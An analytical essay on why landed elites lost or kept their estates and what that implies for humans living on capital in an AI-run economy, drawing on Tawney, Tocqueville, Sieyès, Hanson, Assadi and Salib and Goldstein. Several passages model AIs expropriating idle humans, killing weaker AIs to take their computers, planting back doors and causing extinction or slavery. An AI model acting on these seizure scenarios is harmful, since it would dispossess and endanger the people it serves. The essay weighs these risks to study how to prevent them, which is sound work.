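# The expropriation of idle landed elites, and whether humans could live off capital in an AI economy

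## What an idle landowner is, and why the question arises for AI

In an AI economy, AI systems would do nearly all productive work and human labour would earn little or nothing. A common view is that people would then live on rent from land, dividends from shares and other returns on capital, while the law protected their holdings much as it does today. Landed elites, small groups that hold much of a country's farmland and live mainly on the rent, did roughly this for centuries. From the French Revolution onwards, revolutionary governments and land reformers took many of their estates, with or without payment, but elsewhere such families kept their land through successive regimes. Scholars disagree about why some owners lost everything and others almost nothing, and the answer matters to anyone who expects to live on capital without wages.

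The economist Robin Hanson (2016) argues in *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* that once robots do nearly every job, human income has to come from assets such as stock, patents and real estate. Asset values should rise about as fast as the economy, which he thinks might double every month, compared with about every fifteen years today. People who start with few assets would gain little from this growth, and Hanson says that those without enough assets, insurance or charity could starve. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, start from the same gap in asset ownership (AGI is artificial general intelligence, which they take to include full robotics). They compare several remedies, including universal basic capital, in which a government gives citizens assets, such as shares in an index fund or in AI companies, so that they can live off the dividends. The government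 may also restrict the sale of these assets.

Assadi gives the most uncompromising version in *The case for AI property rights*, an essay last edited in January 2026. He expects humans to become "pure rentiers" and argues that the general rules of property would protect them, provided AI systems held property too. In AXRP's *48* (2026), a podcast interview, the host Daniel Filan asked Assadi to picture the year 2100, when humans own land and companies but AIs do basically all the work. Filan raised the worry that those doing useful things might exclude those doing nothing.

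All this assumes that wages vanish, which near-complete automation does not guarantee. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models an economy in which the automated share of tasks approaches 100%, and finds that labour income need not collapse if technology makes the remaining human work productive enough, or capital accumulates fast enough, to offset the shrinking range of tasks left to people. The further wages fall, the more people would have to rely on income from capital.

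Writers on the subject often cite the aristocracy. The essay *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* explains the comparison most fully. Before industrialisation, a small landowning class held almost all the capital, controlled politics and lived on rents. The new factories, railways and canals needed enormous amounts of capital, so the landowners should have been perfectly placed to benefit, yet within one or two centuries they had become minor players, often without violence. In a discussion of *On Owning Galaxies*, a commenter likened the coming transition to the one in which industrial capitalists displaced the landed gentry. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* presents the same history as reassuring, because although the class lost its dominance, most of the new wealth did not come at the aristocrats' expense and many of them prospered.

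Readers of the first essay disagreed about the facts. One objected that the heirs of European nobility are still very rich on average. Others replied that most of the nobility has gone, and that people notice the dynasties that survived and forget the rest. Both claims can be true, so anecdotes about surviving dukes settle little. One commenter wished for a pie chart of what became of aristocrats during the industrial revolution, which would be better evidence.

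Retirees are a more hopeful comparison for humans than landed elites are, but probably a less close one. Hanson argues that in a world run by emulations, which are computer copies of human brains, the emulations might leave humans in peace, since people today rarely kill retirees and take their property. Trammell and Ho add that essentially every developed country makes large transfers to the destitute, the disabled and the elderly. But most workers have old parents and expect to grow old themselves, whereas a tenant farmer had no prospect of becoming a lord. Assadi doesn't rely heavily on the retiree comparison, because humans have peculiar norms about old people.

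### When an owner counts as idle

An idle owner is one whose removal would leave output unchanged, because others supply the labour, management and investment. Suppose an estate yields 100 a year, of which the tenants keep 50 and the owner takes 50 in rent. If the estate would still yield 100 without the owner, the owner is idle. If it would yield only 80, because nobody else would pay for drains and seed, the owner contributes 20 and so may be overpaid but is not idle.

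The test measures the owner's contribution to output. The land is productive whether or not the landlord exists, and someone will receive the 50 either way. The result also depends on how long one waits. Because ditches take years to silt up, an estate may yield 100 in the year after its owner disappears and 80 a decade later. Seizing land can also reduce output in a way that an owner's disappearance would not, because other owners may fear losing their land too and stop investing. A bad harvest after a revolution therefore does not prove that the old landlords contributed anything.

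People often confuse idleness with lacking a public function or living elsewhere. A public function is a service that owners perform for others, such as defence, justice, local government, teaching or nursing. It differs from productive work as Adam Smith defined it in *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Nations* (1776), where a manufacturing worker adds value to materials but a menial servant's labour adds to the value of nothing. By that standard a magistrate is unproductive too, though few people would want to do without one. A squire who has never managed a farm may still hold the local court, so removing him would leave the harvest unchanged but deprive the district of its judge.

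An absentee landlord lets land in a district where he does not live, but his absence does not make him idle. He may employ a good steward and pay for new barns, which makes him more useful than a landowner who lives on his estate all year, hunts, and invests nothing. Absence can still do political damage, since tenants who never see their landlord have little reason to defend him.

The English economic historian R. H. Tawney based his theory of property on the idea of function. In *The Acquisitive Society* (1920), he defined a function as an activity that embodies a social purpose and for which the person performing it answers to some higher authority. *Property and Creative Work*, a chapter of the same book, applies the idea to landowners. Tawney wrote that English landowners long continued to perform public duties in return for their estates, "however capriciously and tyrannically", while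 the French nobility "retained its rights and abdicated its functions" and suffered for it. This is a moral judgment made 130 years after the French Revolution, and it needs checking against what French landowners actually did and which of them lost their land.

Tawney also saw that property does not divide cleanly into earned and idle, and he ranked nine kinds by how closely they are tied to work. Payment for personal services comes first, land and tools used by their owners third, urban ground rents eighth, and mineral royalties last. Much agricultural rent comes fifth, as pure interest, because the owner provides no personal service for it but it reflects a real economic cost that somebody must bear under any system of ownership. He classed shares in companies run by others as "passive property", because they yield an income whether or not the shareholder does anything. An index fund,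 which universal basic capital might give every citizen, would also be passive property.

"Idle" was also an accusation, often made by people who wanted the land taken from its owners. Tawney, for example, proposes in *The Functional Society*, another chapter of his book, that the state resume the ownership of minerals and urban land. The chapter holds that the Irish landlord lost his place because he was "an owner and nothing more", but concedes that some rural landlords, "perhaps many", were partners in the risky business of farming and earned part of their income. Tawney was most scornful of London's ground landlords, who by his figure received $64 million a year from the inhabitants for no service. John Stuart Mill, whom he quotes, had similarly argued in 1848 that property in land is justified only so far as the proprietor improves it, and that no sound theory had ever allowed the owner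 to be a mere "sinecurist", the holder of a paid post without duties.

Thomas Piketty, quoted in the London Review of Books piece *Capital and Ideology*, argues that the upper classes "instinctively abandoned idleness and invented meritocracy" because they feared losing everything they owned under universal suffrage. If he is right, owners changed how they presented themselves, and perhaps how they lived, because being called idle was dangerous. In that case, neither the pamphlets against landlords nor the landlords' own accounts of their usefulness can be taken at face value. Better evidence is who paid for improvements, who ran the courts, and what happened to output when owners left.

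### Ways of losing property, and what payment is worth

Expropriation is the compulsory taking of property by a state, with or without payment. Confiscation is expropriation without payment. Land reform is a state programme that changes who owns farmland or the terms on which owners rent it out. A legal ceiling on rents is therefore land reform, even though no owner loses their land. Seizing a factory is expropriation but not land reform.

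Taxes and inflation can also expropriate landowners, less visibly than seizure does. A landlord who collects 50 in rent and owes 45 in land tax still owns the land but keeps only a tenth of the rent. Tawney wanted inheritance taxes so high that heirs would receive little more than personal possessions, which would have ended the great fortunes within a generation without seizing any estates. Inflation leaves the land itself intact but reduces the real value of claims fixed in money, such as fixed rents and, above all, government bonds that landlords have had to accept in exchange for their land.

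The line between compensated expropriation and confiscation is therefore partly a matter of arithmetic. The real compensation ratio is what an owner received, after inflation, divided by what the property was worth:

$$R = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{C_t}{P_t}$$

Here $V$ is the land's value at the date of taking, $C_t$ is the payment in year $t$, and $P_t$ is the price level in year $t$, set to 1 at the date of taking. A ratio of 1 means full payment and a ratio of 0 means confiscation.

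Suppose a state takes land worth 100 and pays for it in five yearly instalments of 20, while prices double every year. By the time the first instalment arrives, prices have doubled, so it buys what 10 would have bought at the start. The later ones are worth 5, 2.5, 1.25 and about 0.6. The owner receives about 19 in all, a ratio of 0.19 to the land's original value, even though the government makes every payment it promised. If the state had paid the first instalment on the day it took the land and the rest at yearly intervals, the owner would have received about 39.

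The formula overstates compensation in one respect, because it ignores the delay in payment. With stable prices it gives a ratio of 1 for the same five instalments, but an owner who could have earned 5 per cent a year elsewhere would value them at only about 87. The choice of $V$ also matters. If officials assess land at half its market price and pay that amount promptly in money that holds its value, the owner is fully compensated under the law but still loses half the land's market value.

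### The cases and the rival explanations

The historical cases cover most of these possibilities. The last column of the table shows whether owners received any payment, not the real compensation ratio. In East Asia, for example, owners could receive payment worth far less than their land.

| Place | Years | Who lost | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1789–1825 | The Church; nobles who fled the Revolution | Little at first; an indemnity for the nobles in 1825 |
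| Russia | 1861–1930 | Noble landlords, later better-off peasants | Yes for land ceded to freed serfs after 1861; none after 1917 |
| Japan, Taiwan, South Korea | After 1945 | Landlords with tenants | Yes, largely in bonds or instalments |
| India | From 1948 | Princely houses and large landlords | In part |
| Germany | After 1918 | Former ruling princes | Settlements left them with much of their property |
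| Hawaii, Britain | Since the 1960s | Owners of the land under leased homes | Yes |

Russia is the extreme case. Assadi recounts that the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation between 1918 and 1921, and he told AXRP that they also confiscated almost all the country's land. The British conquest of India, by contrast, left many owners in place. He notes that some royal houses older than British rule kept their lands until 1948, after that rule had ended.

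There are four competing explanations for this record. Assadi argues that even idle owners are safe because secure property is worth so much to everyone else, and any seizure would make the remaining owners fear they may be next. Tawney argues that a society tolerates owners for the services they perform and turns on them once the services stop. A third explanation is political. Owners lose their land when power passes to rulers who neither belong to their class nor depend on it, regardless of whether the owners are useful. *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* argues that the original owners can keep everything they have and still become insignificant, because new wealth goes to others.

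## The view that general property rules protect owners who do nothing

Robin Hanson made an early case for this view in *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He had asked his law and economics undergraduates what sort of future robots they wanted, and most chose weak ones with lower status than humans. Two dozen experts at a workshop around the same time were mostly willing to accept powerful robots, but agreed that it was very important for the robots to have the right values. Hanson thought both groups had missed the big picture.

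Hanson wrote that someone who had to leave their country would want company they liked, cheap goods, demand for their skills, and protection from theft and violence. They would not look for a nation of short and sickly people, or choose one by reading surveys of its inhabitants' values. Someone choosing a country to retire to would want much the same, but would care less about demand for their skills. Humans would be in the retiree's position once robots became vastly more capable than people, so Hanson concluded that humans should mainly want robots to be law-abiding enough to respect human property rights. His condition was that robots use the same law among themselves as they use with humans. Robots could repeal a special law for humans without disturbing their own affairs, but breaking a shared law would put their own property at risk.

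*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a reply to Hanson, objects that an AI that wanted humans to be happy would in principle be far better for them than one that merely traded with them. That is hard to deny, but such values may not last. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an AXRP interview with Daniel Filan, Assadi said he expects the first AIs to be quite easy to align with human wishes. Later generations would drift away from those wishes, and humans would then need an economic and political system that still preserved their property. Law also requires less agreement than shared values do. *Seek Peace, Not Values*, another Overcoming Bias post, notes that people have long used trade, contracts, law and treaties to keep the peace with strangers who look, talk and act differently.

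By 2016 Hanson was arguing that human retirees would have allies in retired emulations. In his scenario, emulated minds become less flexible after a career that feels to them like a century or two, then retire to a life of leisure at a slower speed. The main danger to humans would be a war or revolution among the emulations, which run about a thousand times faster than people and might fit a few millennia of history into a few years. Retired emulations would face similar risks, so they would help humans keep the emulations' civilization stable. But emulations are copies of people and presumably share human feelings about the old. Assadi tries to make the argument work for AIs without such feelings.

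### Why taking from one group alarms the others

Assadi told AXRP that if nobody owned houses, he would have to go from door to door every day looking for an empty one. Ownership also rewards effort, since a restaurateur who keeps the profit has more reason to run a good restaurant than one on a fixed salary. Neither benefit depends on an instinctive love of property. Hunter-gatherer bands commonly obliged hunters to share their kills, and they ridiculed, ostracised and occasionally murdered skilled hunters who were not generous enough. Assadi infers that secure property comes from the need to coordinate rather than from human nature, so AIs could have the same reasons to respect it.

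He then argues that when a powerful group takes everything from a weaker one, other owners start to fear they may be next. Even those who keep their property lose out, because people who expect to be robbed stop working and investing, so there is less to buy.

Assadi uses the example of Alaska, whose total wealth, excluding federal property, he estimates at roughly $1 trillion. The other forty-nine states could pass a constitutional amendment stripping Alaskans of all their rights, and could easily win any resulting civil war. He accepts that they don't do this partly because other Americans care about Alaskans, but he thinks the biggest reason is that taking everything from Alaskans would destroy trust in property and bring economic catastrophe.

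The example illustrates the argument but gives it little support, and Assadi told AXRP that he was not offering the hypothetical as evidence. Alaskans work, vote and own guns, so their safety doesn't establish which of these protects them, or whether they would be as safe without any of them. Assadi's main evidence is the collapse of the Russian economy under War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of 1918 to 1921, which harmed productive owners as well as idle ones.

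Finally, Assadi extends the argument to AIs. He proposes that AIs with lasting goals should have the right to earn wages and to own shares, land and bonds, which would give them something to lose. Even an AI that cared only about paperclips could work, invest and spend its money on paperclips, and it would have to weigh that steady supply against the risks of revolution. Humans might by then contribute nothing, but seizing their property would still weaken the rules that protected every AI's own property.

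*Might law save us from uncaring AI* argues that such rules can hold because a very large group commits itself in advance to defend whoever is under attack. Anyone who wants to rob a minority must secretly recruit a majority, and each person they approach has reason to report them. Even if they succeed, the winners then belong to a smaller group with a precedent for robbing minorities, and many of them must expect a significant chance of being robbed next. These reasons would apply to AIs as much as to people. Compassion and conformity may also help keep human societies stable, but the essay expresses less confidence that AIs would have them.

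The essay argues that the main danger is an obvious dividing line. If everyone can tell who is on which side, would-be attackers can count on their own side to join in without conspiring beforehand. The remaining owners may also see a robbery along such a line as a special case, which gives them less reason to expect another. The essay therefore warns against separate laws for humans and robots, and suggests that a wide variety of robots and human–robot amalgams would make the line harder to see.

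### When taking would pay

Assadi says his argument works only if AIs would lose more than they gained by abandoning the existing property system. He doesn't put numbers on this condition, but an invented example illustrates it.

Suppose one group of AIs holds 20 per cent of all wealth, humans hold 10 per cent, and other AIs hold the rest. Several groups could seize the human property together, and this one would get a quarter of it, or 2.5 per cent of all wealth. Let $W$ be the group's own wealth, $H$ the wealth of humans, and $s$ the group's share of the spoils. The group breaks even if it expects to lose this fraction of its own holdings as a result:

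$$\ell^{*} = \frac{sH}{W} = \frac{0.25 \times 10}{20} = 12.5\%$$

Taking humans' wealth is profitable for the group only if the expected loss is below 12.5 per cent. If humans hold 1 per cent of wealth, the group gains 0.25 and the threshold falls to 1.25 per cent.

A group that seizes humans' property can lose by becoming a later victim itself and through damage to the economy. Suppose the seizure creates a 4 per cent chance that the group will later lose everything, and otherwise reduces the value of its property by 2 per cent. Its expected loss is then about 6 per cent of its property. The group would gain overall from the seizure if humans held 10 per cent of wealth, but not if they held 1 per cent.

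On these figures, humans become safer as their share shrinks, because AIs would gain less by seizing it and would still expect to lose as much. But AIs might see the seizure of a small amount of property from an unusual group as a special case, and the expected loss could then fall below even 1.25 per cent. The calculation also leaves out any losses from fighting. Assadi thinks humans might be able to destroy things that AIs valued, as insurgents have often done to stronger opponents, though his argument doesn't depend much on this.

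Whether general property rules protect idle owners therefore depends on how strongly other owners would react to a seizure. An AI that saw no resemblance between itself and an idle human would have little reason to react.

### Filan's dividing line and Assadi's reply

Filan's main objection in the AXRP interview was that property helps useful workers coordinate and gives them a reason to invest, so its benefits are much smaller when the owners do nothing useful. AIs could draw a line between those who produce something and those who produce nothing, and expropriate only the second group. An AI that did modest but useful work would be on the safe side of that line, even if other AIs were far more capable. The line is as obvious as any that *Might law save us from uncaring AI* warns about.

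Assadi replied by imagining AIs of three levels of ability, A, B and C, with A the weakest. The A systems still have jobs when humans have none. But if AI progress continues, newer systems will eventually make the A systems obsolete too, and they will then be in the same position as the humans, with savings but no work. If they helped to establish the rule that "the useless ones can be liquidated", it will apply to them. Each generation of AI that expects to become obsolete therefore has a reason to protect idle owners.

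This is a good reply, because it makes idleness something that will happen to most AIs, not just to humans. But it works only if each AI expects to become obsolete, expects to still own its property when that happens, and cares about what follows. An AI could avoid the problem by spending its savings while it still had a job, or by passing them to a successor that shared its goals. It might also care so little about the distant future that it would accept a large loss later for a sure gain now.

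Assadi himself suggested that AIs might never become obsolete because someone could keep upgrading them, and asked why humans couldn't be upgraded too. Filan thought AIs would have an advantage, since their designers know how they were trained and can build them to accept improvements, whereas evolution did not design human brains for this. Both thought AI progress would plausibly continue after humans became obsolete. But Filan could imagine a time when no further physical improvement was possible, and Assadi suggested that changing fashions and forms of business might still put older AIs out of work, though he called this very speculative.

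They also discussed a harder case, in which humans do no work, the smartest possible AIs make up 60 per cent of the workforce, and weaker AIs make up the rest. The smartest AIs will never become obsolete, so they have nothing to fear for themselves. But Assadi argued that the weaker ones might respond to a seizure of human property with a sort of general strike, or demand higher wages because their own savings were no longer safe. The seizure might then cost more than it was worth.

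Filan pointed out that the smartest AIs could kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers, which no human conqueror could do. Assadi answered that AIs facing expropriation might destroy their own data centres, leaving nothing to steal. He added that an efficient economy might always need small models for simple, repetitive work, so the victors would just have to replace the ones they killed. Filan agreed that tiny models would be useful, but thought it was unclear how hard it would be to destroy valuable computers.

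But the threat of a strike doesn't remove Filan's original objection. Weaker AIs would strike only if they saw the attack on humans as a threat to themselves. If they believed the stronger AIs would always spare anyone with a job, and expected to keep their own jobs, they would go on working.

Filan also worried that the first AI to seize human property could remove much of the reason for others to hold back. If 100 AIs each had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of trying, the chance that at least one would try is about 39 per cent. More AIs would mean more owners with a stake in the rules, but also more potential thieves. Assadi found the possibility somewhat concerning, and suggested that AIs might police each other to protect the system. That would work against a thief acting alone, but much less well if many other AIs supported the theft.

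### Taxpayers and pensioners

Taxpayers who support pensioners offer another comparison in favour of the optimistic view. Workers give up part of their income to old people they have never met because becoming outlaws, or leaving a country where their business is doing well, would be worse for them. They rarely do it out of love for the elderly. AIs might support humans through taxes out of the same self-interest, as long as the taxes were bearable. A tax of 99 per cent, or a ban on AIs working, would give them a reason to leave or rebel.

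These pensioners are in a weaker position than the retirees in Hanson's argument. Someone who lives on savings needs other people to leave their property alone, but someone who lives on a state pension also needs the government to keep collecting taxes to pay for it. Pensioners can help secure this by voting, and most workers have reason to support it because they have old parents and expect to grow old themselves.

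Assadi's obsolescence argument answers part of this objection. An AI that expects to become useless has much the same reason to protect useless owners as a worker has to protect pensions. He also suggested on AXRP that AIs might want to retire and enjoy their wealth, though he had no idea whether they would. Filan replied that people building AIs would prefer ones that don't want to retire. But pensions are also protected because workers have old parents and pensioners can vote, and the argument offers no substitute for either. Humans might keep control of elections after losing their economic importance, but that is a separate assumption about politics that the property argument does not establish.

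The safety of old people is also weak evidence for the power of law. As *Might law save us from uncaring AI* points out, most people would not want to rob the elderly even if they could do so safely. Criminals, hated minorities and some foreigners would make a better test, because many people would not mind stealing from them. The essay's guess, made without extensive research, is that such groups usually fare much better under law than they would without it.

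### Salib and Goldstein's case for trade

People and companies that cannot vote can still have secure property if others benefit from dealing with them. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) gives the examples of non-citizens and foreign corporations in the United States. American courts enforce their contracts, and few governments tax such outsiders so heavily that their rights become worthless, because that would destroy the gains from trading with them. Salib and Goldstein want AIs to have rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for injuries. Their proposal resembles Assadi's, but their reasoning is very different.

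They argue that under present law humans and AIs would face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does. In their simplified model, a side that attacks alone gets 5,000 and its victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000, and if neither does, each gets 3,000. Enforceable contracts would also let the two sides trade, which gives each side 3 per exchange. One exchange is worth far less than a successful attack, but after 1,667 exchanges each side has earned more than 5,000. An attack would end the trade, so peace becomes the better choice.

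The model leaves out discounting, which means valuing later gains less than present ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally increase the number of exchanges needed. But if the discount is steep enough, no number of exchanges would suffice. When each exchange is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, an endless series is worth only about 3,000, which is still less than the payoff from attacking alone.

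Humans must also have something to sell. They could sell land and other resources to AIs, but Salib and Goldstein accept that this would protect them only until the resources were sold. After that, humans would need their labour to remain valuable. Comparative advantage might keep it valuable even if AIs were better at every task. In their example, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. She would lose $500 of paid work, so she hires an accountant who takes an hour and charges $300. For the same reason, an AI short of computer chips might hire humans to maintain its servers and use the chips it saved for more valuable work.

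This works only if employing humans doesn't use up whatever the AI is short of. Humans can live without advanced chips, but they need energy. Salib and Goldstein write that if energy were the scarce resource, AIs would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let humans starve. They say explicitly that private-law rights would not keep humans safe once humans had nothing to offer.

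Their argument therefore protects people who are useful to AIs. Assadi's is meant to protect people who aren't, which he told AXRP was the difference between the two proposals. But his argument relies on a less certain loss. An AI that kills a trading partner is certain to lose that partner's trade, while an AI that robs an idle owner loses only if the robbery scares others.

### The conditions Assadi sets

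Assadi limits his argument to a world of gradual change with many AIs that coordinate imperfectly. If a single AI held the other 90 per cent of wealth in the earlier calculation, it could take all of the humans' 10 per cent. It would break even if it lost about 11 per cent of its own wealth as a result, which is close to the earlier threshold. But with no other owners to frighten, it would expect to lose almost nothing. Assadi puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself without needing more chips, at 5 to 10 per cent. Otherwise he expects AIs to gain power gradually within the human economy.

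Gradual change matters because it gives AIs time to acquire property under human law. Assadi notes that AIs have very uneven abilities. When he wrote the essay, systems that could solve hard mathematics problems still struggled to book a flight. He therefore expects a long period in which humans and AIs need each other. By the time human labour became obsolete, AIs would already hold property under human-made rules. He is much less confident about a powerful society of AIs that appeared suddenly, which he compares to conquests in which the two sides shared no legal system.

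Assadi's argument requires that AIs cannot act as one, because he thinks property exists to solve coordination problems. AIs that could act as one would have no such problem, so they could agree to take from humans and never from each other. Assadi doubts that they will reach this point. Even rational parties may hide what they know or be unable to commit to a promise, and neural networks are too opaque for AIs to solve the problem by showing each other their code. Two AIs might jointly build a third to enforce their agreement, but one of them could secretly give it a back door.

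Filan pressed Assadi on AIs that were merely much better at coordinating than humans, since humans take what they like from animals. Assadi replied that humans can understand an offer to trade, while animals can't. Amazon uses legal and technical arrangements that a man selling ice cream on a beach may never understand, yet it doesn't take his property. But the ice cream man is still selling something, so his example doesn't show that owners who do nothing would be safe. AIs might also need very little coordination to exploit an obvious dividing line, because each could guess what the others would do without negotiating.

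Assadi told AXRP that even if AIs had property rights, the chance of an outcome such as human extinction or slavery would be about 5 to 10 per cent, and perhaps twice that if they did not. He also expects wars and revolutions to continue, and some people to lose their property in them. He accepts that taking part of a weaker group's property, unlike taking all of it, can be economically rational. His argument therefore gives human owners less assurance against a heavy tax or a partial seizure than against losing everything.

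## The view that owners without a function lose their property

The view opposed to Assadi's, that people tolerate owners only for their services, is much older than Tawney.

The classic statement of this view is *What Is the Third Estate?* (1789), a pamphlet by the French clergyman Emmanuel-Joseph Sieyès. The Third Estate was the legal name for everyone who belonged to neither the clergy nor the nobility. The pamphlet sold more than 30,000 copies within weeks, and printers may have produced as many as 300,000 in all, according to Lembcke and Weber's introduction to his political theory (2014).

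Sieyès says a nation needs farming, industry, trade, and services ranging from the sciences to menial chores, and that the Third Estate does all of this work. By his count it also supplies nineteen-twentieths of the people in the army, the law, the Church and the administration, while nobles take only the posts that bring money or honour. He then applies what amounts to the removal test for idleness, arguing that the nation would be better off without the privileged order because abler people would fill the top posts. He calls a whole class that consumes the best of the product without helping to make it "foreign to the nation because of its idleness". Filan uses the same reasoning in worrying that AIs might expropriate only the non-producers.

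In a footnote, Sieyès exempts the clergy from his polemic. He regards them as a profession with a public duty, and the nobles as a caste without function or use. This distinction makes his argument easier to test, because if function protects property, working priests should have fared better than nobles.

But he objected to the nobles' separate laws, exemptions and representatives as strongly as to their idleness. He accepted that any large country contains some idle individuals, so a commoner who lived on his rents would still have belonged to the nation. The nobles' idleness was also not entirely their choice, because the law discouraged them from entering commerce and the liberal professions, according to Columbia College's *The French Revolution*.

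Henri de Saint-Simon's *The Organizer* (1819) applies the removal test in a parable. If France suddenly lost its 3,000 best scientists, artists, engineers, bankers, farmers and craftsmen, it would become a "lifeless corpse" and need at least a generation to recover. If it kept them all but lost 30,000 others in a day, the French would grieve because they are kind-hearted, but the state would suffer no harm. The 30,000 include the king's brother, the ministers, cardinals, prefects and judges, and the 10,000 richest proprietors who lived like nobles.

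Saint-Simon's list of useless people is much longer than Sieyès's because it includes those who govern. A country does need judges, so he must mean that others could easily take their places. But the harvest would come in even if nobody replaced the 10,000 proprietors on his list. The parable removes these owners but leaves their property rights intact, so their heirs would collect the same rents.

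### Rent as an income nobody earned

Economists reached a similar view of landlords through David Ricardo's theory, which explains rent by differences in the quality of land. Suppose three fields each take the same labour and seed, worth 60 sacks of grain, and yield 100, 80 and 60 sacks. A farmer on the worst field just covers his costs and can pay no rent. Competition among farmers lets the owners of the better fields charge 40 and 20. If the population then grows, the price of grain rises until it is worth farming a fourth field that yields only 50. The same costs now amount to 50 sacks, so rents on the first three fields rise to 50, 30 and 10. The landlords have done nothing, but their total income has risen from 60 sacks to 90, and each sack is worth more than before.

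Mill writes in *The Principles of Political Economy* that landowners are the only sizeable class whose claim on output comes from owning something nobody produced. He says they grow richer "as it were in their sleep" and asks how it would have wronged them if society had reserved the right from the beginning to tax the increase. Henry George went further in *Progress and Poverty* (1879), proposing to tax away existing rent as well, which would leave owners with their titles but little income from them. *Mill's Principles of Political Economy*, a guide to the book's chapters on land taxes, describes Mill as a direct forerunner of George's movement who stopped well short of it.

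Ricardo's followers hold that a landlord does not earn his rent, however hard he works. A busy magistrate who owns the best field still collects 40 sacks that he did nothing to produce. Any income from the drains and barns he paid for is a return on capital, not rent.

### Why the lightest dues were the most hated

Sieyès, Mill and George argued about what owners deserve, but undeserving people often keep what they have. In *The State of Society in France Before the Revolution of 1789*, Alexis de Tocqueville tries to explain why people turned on the nobles. He begins by asking why the revolution against feudalism broke out in a country where feudal burdens were lighter than in most of continental Europe.

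In 1788, French peasants had much lighter obligations to their lords than peasants in most German states, but hated them more. In most German states, a peasant could not leave the estate, and his lord could bring him back by force if he ran away. He needed the lord's permission to marry or change his occupation, and in some places owed him three days' work a week. The French peasant could come and go as he pleased and often owned his plot. He still had to pay the lord a fee when he bought land, tolls on some roads, dues at markets, and perpetual charges that he had no right to buy out. Almost everywhere, he also had to use the lord's mill.

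Tocqueville's explanation is that the French lord had stopped governing. Parish officers assessed the taxes, repaired the church and built the schools. The peasants elected some of these officers, and the intendant, the king's administrator in the province, appointed the others. The lord was only the "principal inhabitant". Some great nobles kept their own courts, but valued them mainly for the income. In Prussia, Austria and England, landowners still ran the countryside. The English also paid tithes and perpetual rents, but Tocqueville says they scarcely noticed.

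He compares the medieval nobility to a government. People accepted the nobles' charges because the nobles kept order, judged disputes and helped the weak. Once French nobles stopped doing this, the peasant was giving part of his harvest to neighbours who had no more to do with public affairs than he did.

But Tocqueville gives peasant ownership equal weight. A tenant can deduct the tithe from his rent, whereas an owner bears it himself. In the few villages where he found land returns from the early 1790s, there had already been half to two-thirds as many proprietors as in his own day. His comparisons look like this:

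| Place | Did peasants own land? | Did lords still govern them? | Feeling against the old order |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Many did | No | Intense |
| The Rhineland | Yes | Peasants lived almost as freely as in France | Intense |
| Most of Germany | Few did | Yes | Slow to appear |
| England | Fewer than before | Yes | Slight |

Wherever peasants owned land, their lords had also stopped governing, so we cannot tell from Tocqueville's comparison which of the two mattered. Cases of landless tenants under lords who did not govern, or of peasant owners under lords who did, would help to separate them, but he offers neither. If ownership was the main cause, the French peasant was a small proprietor trying to clear his land of other people's claims, and the lord's idleness was secondary. Tocqueville also explains why peasants hated the dues they paid on their own plots, but he does not show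 that they would have hated a lord's ownership of his home farm as much.

The political theorist Hannah Arendt turned his account into a general rule. She argued that people obey or tolerate real power, even when it exploits them, because they sense that it has some use, but they find "wealth without visible function" intolerable. She applied the rule to antisemitism, which she thought reached its height when Jews had lost their public functions and influence and kept only their wealth. By the time Hitler took power, for example, few Jews remained in German banking, where they had held key positions for more than a century.

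Arendt's version leaves out peasant ownership, and her claim that the nobles' loss of power brought no considerable decline in their fortunes doesn't fit the rest of Tocqueville's book. In *Treasures of Hate and Envy*, a lecture on the book, Holmes quotes Tocqueville as saying that the old nobles grew poorer in exact proportion as they lost power. Antisemitism is also a poor test of the rule, because the Nazis murdered Jews regardless of their wealth or occupation. Arendt herself thought the decline of European Jewry only formed the atmosphere for what followed. She wrote that it explained those events as little as the aristocracy's loss of power would by itself explain the French Revolution.

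### From lost duties to lost land

Put together, these accounts suggest a sequence:

1. The state takes over the owners' duties, as royal officials and parish officers did in France.
2. The payments continue, because they depend on legal title and not on any service.
3. Those who pay no longer see what they are paying for, and the income starts to look unearned.
4. The owners lose their defenders. Tocqueville says that by the middle of the eighteenth century hardly any nobles stayed in the countryside except those too poor to leave. Tax records show that the whole upper nobility paid in Paris. Those who stayed behind no longer led the peasants, so they had less reason to help them. English nobles, Tocqueville adds, had to keep in touch with other classes because political liberty forced them to find common ground.
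5. A crisis makes the owners an obvious target. In France the crown ran out of money, largely through military spending, and as Columbia College recounts, Louis XVI had to summon the Estates General for the first time since 1614.

The last step in this sequence is the weakest. Peasants may hate a landlord for generations without getting his land, and a government short of money could raise taxes or default on its debts instead. The sequence explains why nobody would help the owners, but it leaves less clear who would have the power to take their land, or why they would use it.

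Still, the view makes predictions that history could contradict. When a government or a crowd takes land, owners who perform no function should lose theirs first, and useful owners of similar estates should keep theirs or get better terms. Attacks on owners should come after they lose their duties, even if they were harsher when they still governed. A revolution that dispossessed hard-working improvers as thoroughly as absentees would count against the view, as would a landed elite that performed no function for a century and kept all its property.

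Any test of this view has to define what counts as a function before looking at which owners lost their property, because almost any ruined class can be made to look useless afterwards. The writers disagree on the definition. A landlord who drained his fields but held no office would be fairly safe under Mill's standard but exposed under Tocqueville's. A conscientious magistrate who never improved his land would be fairly safe only under Tocqueville's, since Saint-Simon would also have judged him to have no function.

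Even if useful owners did keep their property more often, their usefulness might not be the reason. A lord who runs the local court and calls out the militia is valuable to his neighbours, but he can also defend his property. Holmes notes that a weakening regime may face more open revolt because it represses people less, whatever they think of it. Tocqueville was more interested in why people wanted to rebel than in when they could. The best test would be to look at owners who were useful but defenceless, such as convents that nursed the sick.

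### Rentiers whom nobody attacks

The obvious objection is that many countries have large numbers of idle owners who keep their property. Heirs live on portfolios they did not build, and most small shareholders have no influence on the companies they own. By the removal test, both groups are as idle as the French dukes were.

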